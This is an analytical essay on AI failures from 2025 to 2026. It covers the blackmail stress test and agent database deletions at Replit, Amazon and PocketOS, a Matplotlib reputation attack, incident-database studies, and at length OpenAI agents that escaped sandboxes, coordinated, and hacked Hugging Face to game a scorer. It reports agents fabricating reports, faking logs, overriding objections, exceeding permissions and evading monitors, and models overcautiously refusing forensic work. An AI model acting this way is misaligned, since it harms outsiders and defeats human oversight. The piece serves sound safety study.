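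Finding failures in the laboratory also changes who decides that a system has failed. An injured person can complain and a court can demand records, but the public learns of an elicited failure only if somebody tests for it and publishes the result. Anthropic pointed out that its stress-testing was voluntary. A company that did none would have nothing to report and might look safer. The dispute over contrived scenarios matters because the people who design the test also decide what counts as misbehaviour and how hard to push for it.

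Developers can also train models to avoid a failure they have elicited in a test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the blackmail result as one of several problems Anthropic found when it assessed the Claude 4 models during training. The Jerusalem Post reported that later Claude models, starting with Haiku 4.5, stopped blackmailing people in the test and got perfect scores. Anthropic found that teaching principles along with examples of good behaviour worked better than examples alone.

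A perfect score is hard to interpret because the scenario had become famous and Anthropic had published its code. Claude Opus 4 had already identified the scenario as a test in almost two-thirds of the runs where researchers raised the question, and newer models may recognise it more easily. Anthropic still treats the problem as unsolved.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. One of the five authors works at the UK AI Security Institute.

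## The Replit database deletion: failure as unauthorised action, 2025–2026

In July 2025, a month after Anthropic published its blackmail test with a fictional company, a coding agent deleted the database of SaaStr, a real company that runs an online community for people starting software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to change anything.

### Lemkin's nine days with Replit

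Lemkin was trying out vibe coding on Replit, a service where users describe the software they want and an AI agent writes and runs it. He wanted an app for searching a database of business contacts. He blogged about the experience on 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent caused trouble well before the deletion. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data" and nicknamed it "Replie". At the end of day eight, he still liked its ideas and its writing.

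On day nine, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, which Dhaka Stream says held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin said that the agent then fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible (SFist, 2025).

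Replit recovered the deleted data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had backups and a one-click restore. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reported that Replit also began separating the databases that agents work on from the live ones.

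### Instructions and permissions

An agent's permissions are the actions that other software will carry out at its request. A language model only produces text. To delete a database, it writes a command, and another program runs the command if it includes a valid credential, such as a password or an access token. That program checks the credential but not the reason for the command.

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, one part of the text the model worked from, along with the task, the code and any error messages. It could make a deletion less likely but could not prevent one. If Replit had given the agent a read-only credential for the live database, the database would have rejected the command whatever the model wrote.

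### What a confession is worth

Lemkin asked the agent whether it had "deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze". It answered, in nearly his own words, that it had done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze". It also called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". Many headlines presented these statements as a confession.

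The reply is reasonable evidence of what happened, because the agent's earlier commands were probably still in the text it was working from. It is much weaker evidence of why the agent acted as it did. The model generated its explanation after the event, from a conversation that now included an angry question. A person might write "I panicked" in reply, so, like Sydney's declarations of love, it may only have been a likely way for the conversation to continue. A different question might have led the agent to give a different motive. The agent had also just been wrong about the rollback, which was much easier to check than its own motives.

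Schwartz had the same problem when he asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real. Working notes that an agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, though not conclusive. Investigators could also rerun the situation many times, changing one detail at a time, to see what makes a deletion more likely.

### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. GeekWire reported both accounts.

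| | Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A brief interruption to one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | An AI agent working without human intervention | User error: a misconfigured role, which could happen with any tool |
| Other outages | AI tools had been involved in a second one | No second event affected AWS; a spokesperson said it happened elsewhere in Amazon |

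Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026). Amazon said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro chose to delete the environment. A misconfigured role has no effect until someone or something uses it, and an engineer fixing a small fault would probably not have started by deleting everything. But Kiro could not have deleted the environment if its role had been narrower. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the misconfigured role.

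In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone had deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that that incident's cause was unrelated to AI.

### PocketOS and Matplotlib

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It searched for another, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane describes customers arriving on Saturday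 morning to collect cars from firms that no longer had records of their bookings.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete anything. He blamed Cursor and the hosting company, Railway, and deferred the question of the model's responsibility to a later post. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens did exist, contrary to Crane's claim, but conceded that the process for creating one "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested by software took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour period to those requests.

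This agent also produced a confession, in which it wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. If that was true, the agent took a reckless shortcut but did not knowingly destroy live data. Crane published the text as proof that the agent had ignored its safety rules, but the text is nearly as consistent with a misunderstanding.

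The agent in the fourth case attacked a person's reputation. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The project required human involvement in new code and had reserved that task for beginners. The agent looked up Shambaugh's history and published a post accusing him of insecurity and prejudice, but later apologised. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh called the incident "misaligned AI behavior in the wild" and compared it with Anthropic's blackmail test.

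The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. The operator had told the agent to blog often and had answered its questions with lines like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. Nobody can check the operator's story, because the only public logs cover what the agent did on GitHub.

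### Is this a new kind of failure?

In all four cases, software took an action that nobody had asked for. Wang and colleagues tested whether greater autonomy creates new kinds of failure by comparing agents that work step by step with a user to agents that work largely alone. They searched all 3,754 records in the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database as of 17 June 2026 for agent products, tags and titles. This produced 979 records, or 950 after they removed duplicates. They checked each one against its news sources and excluded 255, mostly because the system was not an agent or the failure did not involve the people using or encountering it.

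That left 695 incidents. In 453 of them the user took part in each step (low autonomy), and in 242 the agent took the lead (high autonomy). The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, and an incident could belong to more than one.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role: people don't know it is an AI, or whom it acts for | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance: people can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
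| Limited visibility: users can't see what it is doing | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control: users can't easily pause or restrict it | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation: it does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it spreads | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention: people see the problem too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention: an attempt to stop it or hand over to a person doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
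| No effective repair: people can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Behavioural drift: its behaviour changes over repeated use | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority: old permissions carry over to new uses | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency: users come to rely on it too much | 49 | 5 |

All 12 modes appear at both levels of autonomy. Boundary violation, the closest match to unauthorised action, occurs in about 38% of incidents at each level. In one low-autonomy example, an Asian student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In a high-autonomy example, a journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

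According to Wang and colleagues, autonomy changes the form a failure takes, whom it affects and whether anyone can undo it. The student could discard her picture, but an agent testing a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the place. That member had never used the agent. The largest difference is in timing, as people saw the problem too late to stop it in 22% of high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the others.

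This is only limited evidence against the idea that agents fail in entirely new ways. The categories are broad, and the researchers acknowledge that they developed them from a collection in which two-thirds of the cases were low-autonomy. Categories developed only from cases involving autonomous agents might have divided the failures differently. The researchers also define agents broadly enough to include Tay and Amazon's Alexa. The high-autonomy cases are mostly recent, so some of the differences may reflect newer products or changes in press coverage.

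The collection is also incomplete. The researchers checked 280 of the records their searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate they missed roughly 230, though none of the 23 needed a new category. Like other incident counts, the collection's counts don't show how often agents fail.

Uber's car had also done irreversible harm to an outsider when it killed a pedestrian in 2018. But the car did only one job, supervised by a driver with three weeks of training, whereas Lemkin was still learning to use an agent that could run almost any command.

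### METR's 44 cases

Wang and colleagues recorded what agents did without guessing at the agents' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* addresses those intentions directly. By mid-2026 it listed 44 cases in which agents took steps "clearly against the user's intention", each rated on two scales. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. They range from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting people who are investigating the agent or trying to shut it down.

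Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests of models' capabilities and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out failures that testers had deliberately provoked, such as the blackmail test. The 18 cases from its own tests are only the most interesting of more than 100 successful cheats, many of them presumably reward hacking, so the list can't show how common or how serious such behaviour usually is.

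Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This imbalance probably reflects what Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. Because all 24 came from company publications, they include none of the four cases described above, which became known through users and the press. METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

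The grading also has a weakness, because an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored each case's exact position within its level, and seven of the cases involved that model. It might score behaviour like its own too leniently, or misjudge what information another agent had. METR published its scoring rules and the individual scores, so others can repeat the grading with people or a different model.

### The deployment or the model

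Wang and colleagues mainly blame deployment, meaning the permissions, backups and approval steps around a model. They argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task when these arrangements change, so a better model may not solve the problem. METR's catalogue suggests disposition as a cause, meaning a model's tendency to overstep or deceive when it has the chance.

A serious loss usually needs both a bad action by an agent and a setup that lets it through. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks and attempt an unrequested deletion in one of every 10,000, or 100 times in all. If their permissions allow a fifth of these attempts, 20 deletions happen. If backups fail in a tenth of those cases, two of the deletions are permanent. Halving any of the three rates halves the permanent losses. Permissions and backups are usually the quickest to change, and Railway changed its deletion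 rule within days.

The deployment explanation calls for research in security engineering and interface design. Researchers could keep the model and task the same, vary the permissions and approval steps, and measure whether a user could have noticed, stopped and reversed a failure. Wang and colleagues also want incident databases to record how many actions an agent took after the last human input and whether anyone could undo the result. They warn that approval steps can fail too, since people who approve hundreds of requests may stop reading them.

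To test the disposition explanation, researchers would run the reverse experiment, keeping permissions fixed and comparing models or training methods. The explanation also gives them reason to work on training models to stop and ask when they meet an obstacle, and to report honestly what they have done.

Some failures are hard to blame on permissions. Replit's agent needed no special access to tell Lemkin that his data was gone for good. The Matplotlib agent was allowed to publish posts, because its operator had told it to keep a blog. An approval step might have stopped the attack, but the operator had deliberately avoided one. That case also blurs the distinction between deployment and disposition, because the operator's setup included a file that gave the agent a combative personality.

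The PocketOS case shows why narrow permissions may not be enough. They limit an agent that uses the credentials it has been given, but this agent looked for another credential when its own did not work. The search would have been harmless if every token within the agent's reach had been narrow. Mistakes in setting permissions are more likely to cause harm when an agent searches persistently and is good at finding weaknesses.

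## The Hugging Face break-in: failure as harm to outsiders, 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test that OpenAI was running. Hugging Face had no part in the test, whereas PocketOS had lost its data to an agent it had chosen to use.

### A test with impossible questions

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could hack. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards that it applies to its public products to see the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access.

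Many of the tasks were broken because the flaw the agent had to use could not expose the flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs had this problem. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned.

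The trouble came mainly from agents that were stuck on their tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, or 22% of the total. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### From a message board to a break-in

Agents had been finding ways around their isolation for two months. On 12 May, during training, one left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied them with software. On 26 May an agent reached the internet through the same service. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the next problem did not learn of its significance. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Security staff rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the messages, and on 7 July OpenAI approved a restart of its experiments.

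On the evening of 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in. By 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large budget of computing time took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then handed out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work directly or indirectly from this coordinator.

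On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on the company's servers, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the others on 13 July.

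The damage was limited. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site. The company still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. The agents had also used accounts on four other online services.

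### An attacker without a name

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, and that the model behind it was "still not known". The company guessed that someone had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open model that had none. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

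Hugging Face ran into a different kind of AI failure when it investigated the break-in. Staff wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models refused because their safety filters could not tell people investigating an attack from people planning one. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open model, on the company's own computers.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's remaining agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led the company to investigate. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and admitted its role the next day, in a post that called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face had noticed and expelled the agents six days before OpenAI knew that anything was seriously wrong.

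Until 21 July, the break-in looked like a crime by someone using AI. OpenAI's admission that one of its models had caused it recast it as a laboratory accident, although the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers was the same. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help and argued that no company could solve AI safety by "working in secret". A week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page account. Fortune (2026) compared it to a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel" and reported heavy pressure on OpenAI to publish its own. OpenAI did so on 26 August, the same day the outside investigators published theirs.

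### A break-in that could not raise the score

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues reached a slightly different conclusion, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer (the program that grades the test) worked, in the hope of fooling it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw.

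The agents could have received full marks on the first night, because they had the right answers and OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got them. They wrongly believed that it would, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the scoring instructions.

The investigators used AI to sort the reasons in the working notes of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

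| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| To see what was there | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program under test | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to reach the scorer for about 60 of them and to find solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, and they note that the two motives are hard to tell apart. With either motive, the attack was reward hacking, like the behavior of the CoastRunners boat, which OpenAI showed again in its August post.

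### The agents that declined

Most agents that came across the attack joined it. Of the 533 active on the message board at the time, over 90% quickly took part. Many had written in their notes that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third vetoed the idea because writing to a real person under false pretences would be social engineering, and the agent that had asked dropped the plan. Even in the middle of a break-in, objections could still change what the agents did, though they rarely did so.

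OpenAI reports that some agents went beyond refusing and took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But the investigators' search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One noted that there was "No user" to notify. OpenAI had given the agents no obvious way to report a problem, but none looked for one.

Agents could also override each other's doubts. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the message as permission.

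### "Rogue" or cheating

Nobody denied that something had failed, and OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". The break-in was a failure in at least two of the four senses, because the agents had harmed an outsider and broken the test's instructions. People disagreed about whether the agents had also pursued an aim of their own.

News reports said that the agents had gone rogue. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed that description to OpenAI, but the company's announcement did not contain the word "rogue". A rogue agent is one that has stopped serving the people who run it. That fits the secret message board and the way some agents ended or damaged their own runs to collect information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to sacrifice its run.

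The word fits other facts badly. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks, according to OpenAI, but the group still mainly tried to get passing scores on OpenAI's test. The agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions in order to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts investigators examined contained faked entries, all of them small trials. The agents often planned how to get past automatic security checks but rarely planned how to hide from people.

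Alan Woodward, a computer security expert, took the opposite view, that the agent had done what it was asked and had cheated. This reading assumes that the agent was really being asked for a passing score. It explains why agents with impossible tasks caused most of the trouble and why they focused so heavily on the scorer. It also avoids attributing to a program a rebellious personality that nobody has demonstrated.

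But "what it was asked" is too generous to the agents, because their instructions limited them to the specified flaw. As KQED wrote, OpenAI's models "were told to hack" but "were not told to leave the building". "Cheating" also understates what happened, because it suggests that the agents spoiled only a test result, when they also broke into Hugging Face.

The two descriptions are compatible. An agent can start with an ordinary wish to pass and end up doing things its developers would have forbidden, and OpenAI's evidence suggests this happened gradually. During one of the training runs that produced the internal model, agents searched their surroundings for hidden files and grading code more and more often, and training rewarded some of this searching. Agents that were supposed to be isolated also messaged each other more often. OpenAI thinks the habit of cooperating spread from tasks in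 which it had trained agents to work together.

### Was it a loss of control?

Others called the break-in the first real loss of control over AI. On this view, the motive matters less because people control a system only if they can notice what it is doing and stop it. OpenAI did neither for 11 days after the message board appeared on 8 July.

However, Hugging Face ended the intrusion without OpenAI's help, OpenAI began shutting down the test on the day of the alert, and no agent could prevent either. OpenAI also did not use several of its existing controls on the test, including its chain-of-thought monitors, which check models' working notes for signs of trouble. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved those monitors with knowledge of this incident, so they should be good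 at detecting it in particular.

In a later experiment, adding the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This supports the view that how a model is deployed matters as much as the model itself. It also suggests that OpenAI could have controlled its models but failed to, which is less alarming than being unable to control them.

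The word "first" is also doubtful. Agents had been reaching the internet without permission since May, and OpenAI had described a separate case on 20 July, the day before its admission, in which a model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub.

Cotra went further than most and judged the event more than halfway to an AI takeover. That judgment depends on what one thinks a takeover requires. If the steps are escaping confinement, finding allies, organising them, overriding objections and seizing other people's computers, the agents took all five without human instruction.

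The agents showed little sign of wanting power for its own sake or of resisting people who tried to stop them. When Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent guessed that the service might be down for maintenance and decided to wait. A group trying to take over would presumably have recognised that someone was fighting back. No one knows whether the agents were more than halfway to behaving like such a group, because later models might acquire such aims easily or never. The investigation did not cover whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

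OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", meaning evidence that, unless developers guard against it, capable agents can now escape technical restrictions, cooperate without approval, and do dangerous things without human instruction. The evidence supports that much. But as a LessWrong commenter had observed about Bing's chatbot, a warning shot is a conclusion that people draw from an event. OpenAI presented the break-in as a lesson for the whole industry, as well as one company's mistake, by calling it a warning "for us and for the world".

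### An investigation by invitation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the working notes, and a copy of the main message board. Outside researchers rarely get this kind of material, and without it nobody could have found out what the agents were looking for.

However, OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. It let the investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the later intrusion into its own network. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations from the working notes to 30. The investigators took no fee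 but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in the future, and that this worry affected "judgment calls" about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say that the report notes anything important OpenAI removed.

There were too many transcripts for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. The model made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators found no case of it lying to them but could not rule it out, and their account of how rarely the agents deceived people depends partly on its analysis.

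Critics compared these arrangements with crash investigations. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB set the scope of its own investigation and examined Uber's management as well as the car's software. The OpenAI investigators, by contrast, agreed to exclude the company's safeguards, its response and its plans to prevent a recurrence.

The comparison is a little unfair to the investigators. The NTSB also relies on companies for technical help, and its Tempe report took 20 months, while the report on the Hugging Face break-in appeared less than seven weeks after the event. Waiting for a public body with the necessary powers would have meant no outside account in August.

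METR itself had proposed a fuller kind of inquiry in an earlier post, in which investigators would also examine whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other conditions, and how training had produced the behaviour. The Hugging Face investigation covered none of these questions about root causes. OpenAI's own report discusses the last one, but the investigators did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

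### California blames the company

State officials focused more on OpenAI than on the agents' motives. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird, a member of the coalition, said that OpenAI had "badly managed a security test". Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August and called the event a "massive artificial intelligence data breach" (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

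California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state also described it as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). In everyday language this is an accusation of negligence, but the suit's legal claims are unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, and public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares.

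According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has tested this allegation, and the number depends on what counts as losing control.

OpenAI's own timeline supports California's case. Staff had seen agents using a message board and the internet in late May, and the company restarted its experiments three days after agents had crashed an internal service. It then gave hacking tasks to tens of thousands of agents without the monitoring it used elsewhere. In OpenAI's defence, it had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. But a company can foresee that agents built to find unknown flaws might find one in their own sandbox, even if it can't foresee which one, and this weakens the defence.

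OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since July. He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. Singling out OpenAI may be unfair, but his point is an awkward answer to the charge that the harm was foreseeable, because OpenAI could have foreseen a risk that every major lab had identified.

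California is asking a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The state also wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two would owe $400,000 in total. The sum could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements separately, but the court's orders would probably matter more than the fines.

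Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," according to Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. He was worried that machines would be blamed in place of their makers, the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a machine's failure. Calling the agents "rogue" does encourage this, since it makes them sound like the culprits. But OpenAI had not really made that argument. In its August post, it admitted that safeguards were missing and that warning signs should have prompted an earlier response.

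### What the break-in changed

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement.

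The letter opens with the concern that companies "could be close to automating AI research", which might speed up progress unpredictably, so it was not clearly a response to the break-in. News of the break-in may have persuaded some people to sign, as Sydney may have helped the pause letter in 2023, but the dates alone don't prove that the break-in had this effect.

The effects inside OpenAI are easier to trace, because the company attributed them to the incident. It paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or testing. Staff now have 30 minutes to show that an alert of the most severe kind is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI introduced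 some of the new security measures partly to prepare for a more capable model, Astra.

OpenAI also built a test of how readily models attack infrastructure when they are stuck. It expanded training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task and stopping, and began building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. The company described much of this as an acceleration of alignment work already under way, so the break-in seems to have changed the priorities of that work.

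Outside the company, the break-in led directly to the METR and Redwood investigation, the states' inquiries and California's suit. By early December 2026, the suit had not produced a court order, and the fuller inquiry into root causes that METR had described had not taken place.

OpenAI's new oversight depends heavily on monitoring, which later findings called into question. In early October the company reported that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California cites both in its complaint, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

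## What incident records, laws, news coverage and surveys count as failure

Incident records, laws, news coverage and opinion surveys are a better test of whether the meaning of AI failure changed than the famous cases are, although each has gaps. The famous cases run from a wrong label on a photo to a break-in by hundreds of agents, which suggests a change. But people remember cases that were new or shocking, so a list of them would show change even if most failures stayed the same.

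### What the incident records contain

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field, counts 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The yearly total stayed under 100 until 2022. The OECD's automated monitor has a broader scope and recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

The press wrote far more about AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the rise could reflect more failures, more users or greater interest from reporters. A business survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey found a less dramatic change. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

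The database gained 109 entries from February to April 2026, and Atherton sorted them into eleven groups. The groups show what kinds of failure people reported, which totals don't. The last column gives the famous case that each group most resembles.

| Group | Entries | Similar famous case |
|---|---|---|
| Scams using faked video, images or voices | 22 | None |
| Political misinformation | 16 | None |
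| Privacy, identity and likeness | 12 | None |
| Faked sexual images and harassment | 11 | None |
| False material in courts, policy and journalism | 10 | *Mata v. Avianca* |
| Chatbots and companions | 9 | The suicide lawsuits |
| Policing and public services | 7 | COMPAS |
| Vehicles, robots and clinical devices | 7 | The Tempe crash |
| Agents and workflow tools | 7 | The Replit deletion |
| Hacking and other malicious use | 5 | The Hugging Face break-in |
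| Gambling and profiling | 3 | None |

The matches are rough, but 64 of the 109 entries resemble none of the famous cases. In most of the scams, the software did what its user wanted. For example, a fraudster asked for a video of a well-known doctor praising a cream and got one. Such cases are failures only because they caused harm, and the blame falls mainly on the fraudster.

One political entry concerns a purportedly AI-generated video, reportedly posted by Donald Trump in February 2026, that showed Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. Google's app had produced much the same insult by mistake in 2015, but a classification error can't explain this video.

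### Why the famous failures are not the common ones

Agents account for about 6% of the entries and scams for 20%. Yet three of the seven agent entries drew wide comment: Amazon's Kiro outage, the PocketOS deletion and the attack on a Matplotlib maintainer. It is still new for an agent to wipe out a company's data, whereas fake endorsements are a familiar scam, now made with better video, and often get only local news coverage.

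Uneven press coverage affects incident counts as well as headlines. If the press reported 10 of 20 accidents caused by agents and 50 of 50,000 deepfake scams in one year, a record based on press reports would contain five scams for every agent accident, when the true ratio is 2,500 to one.

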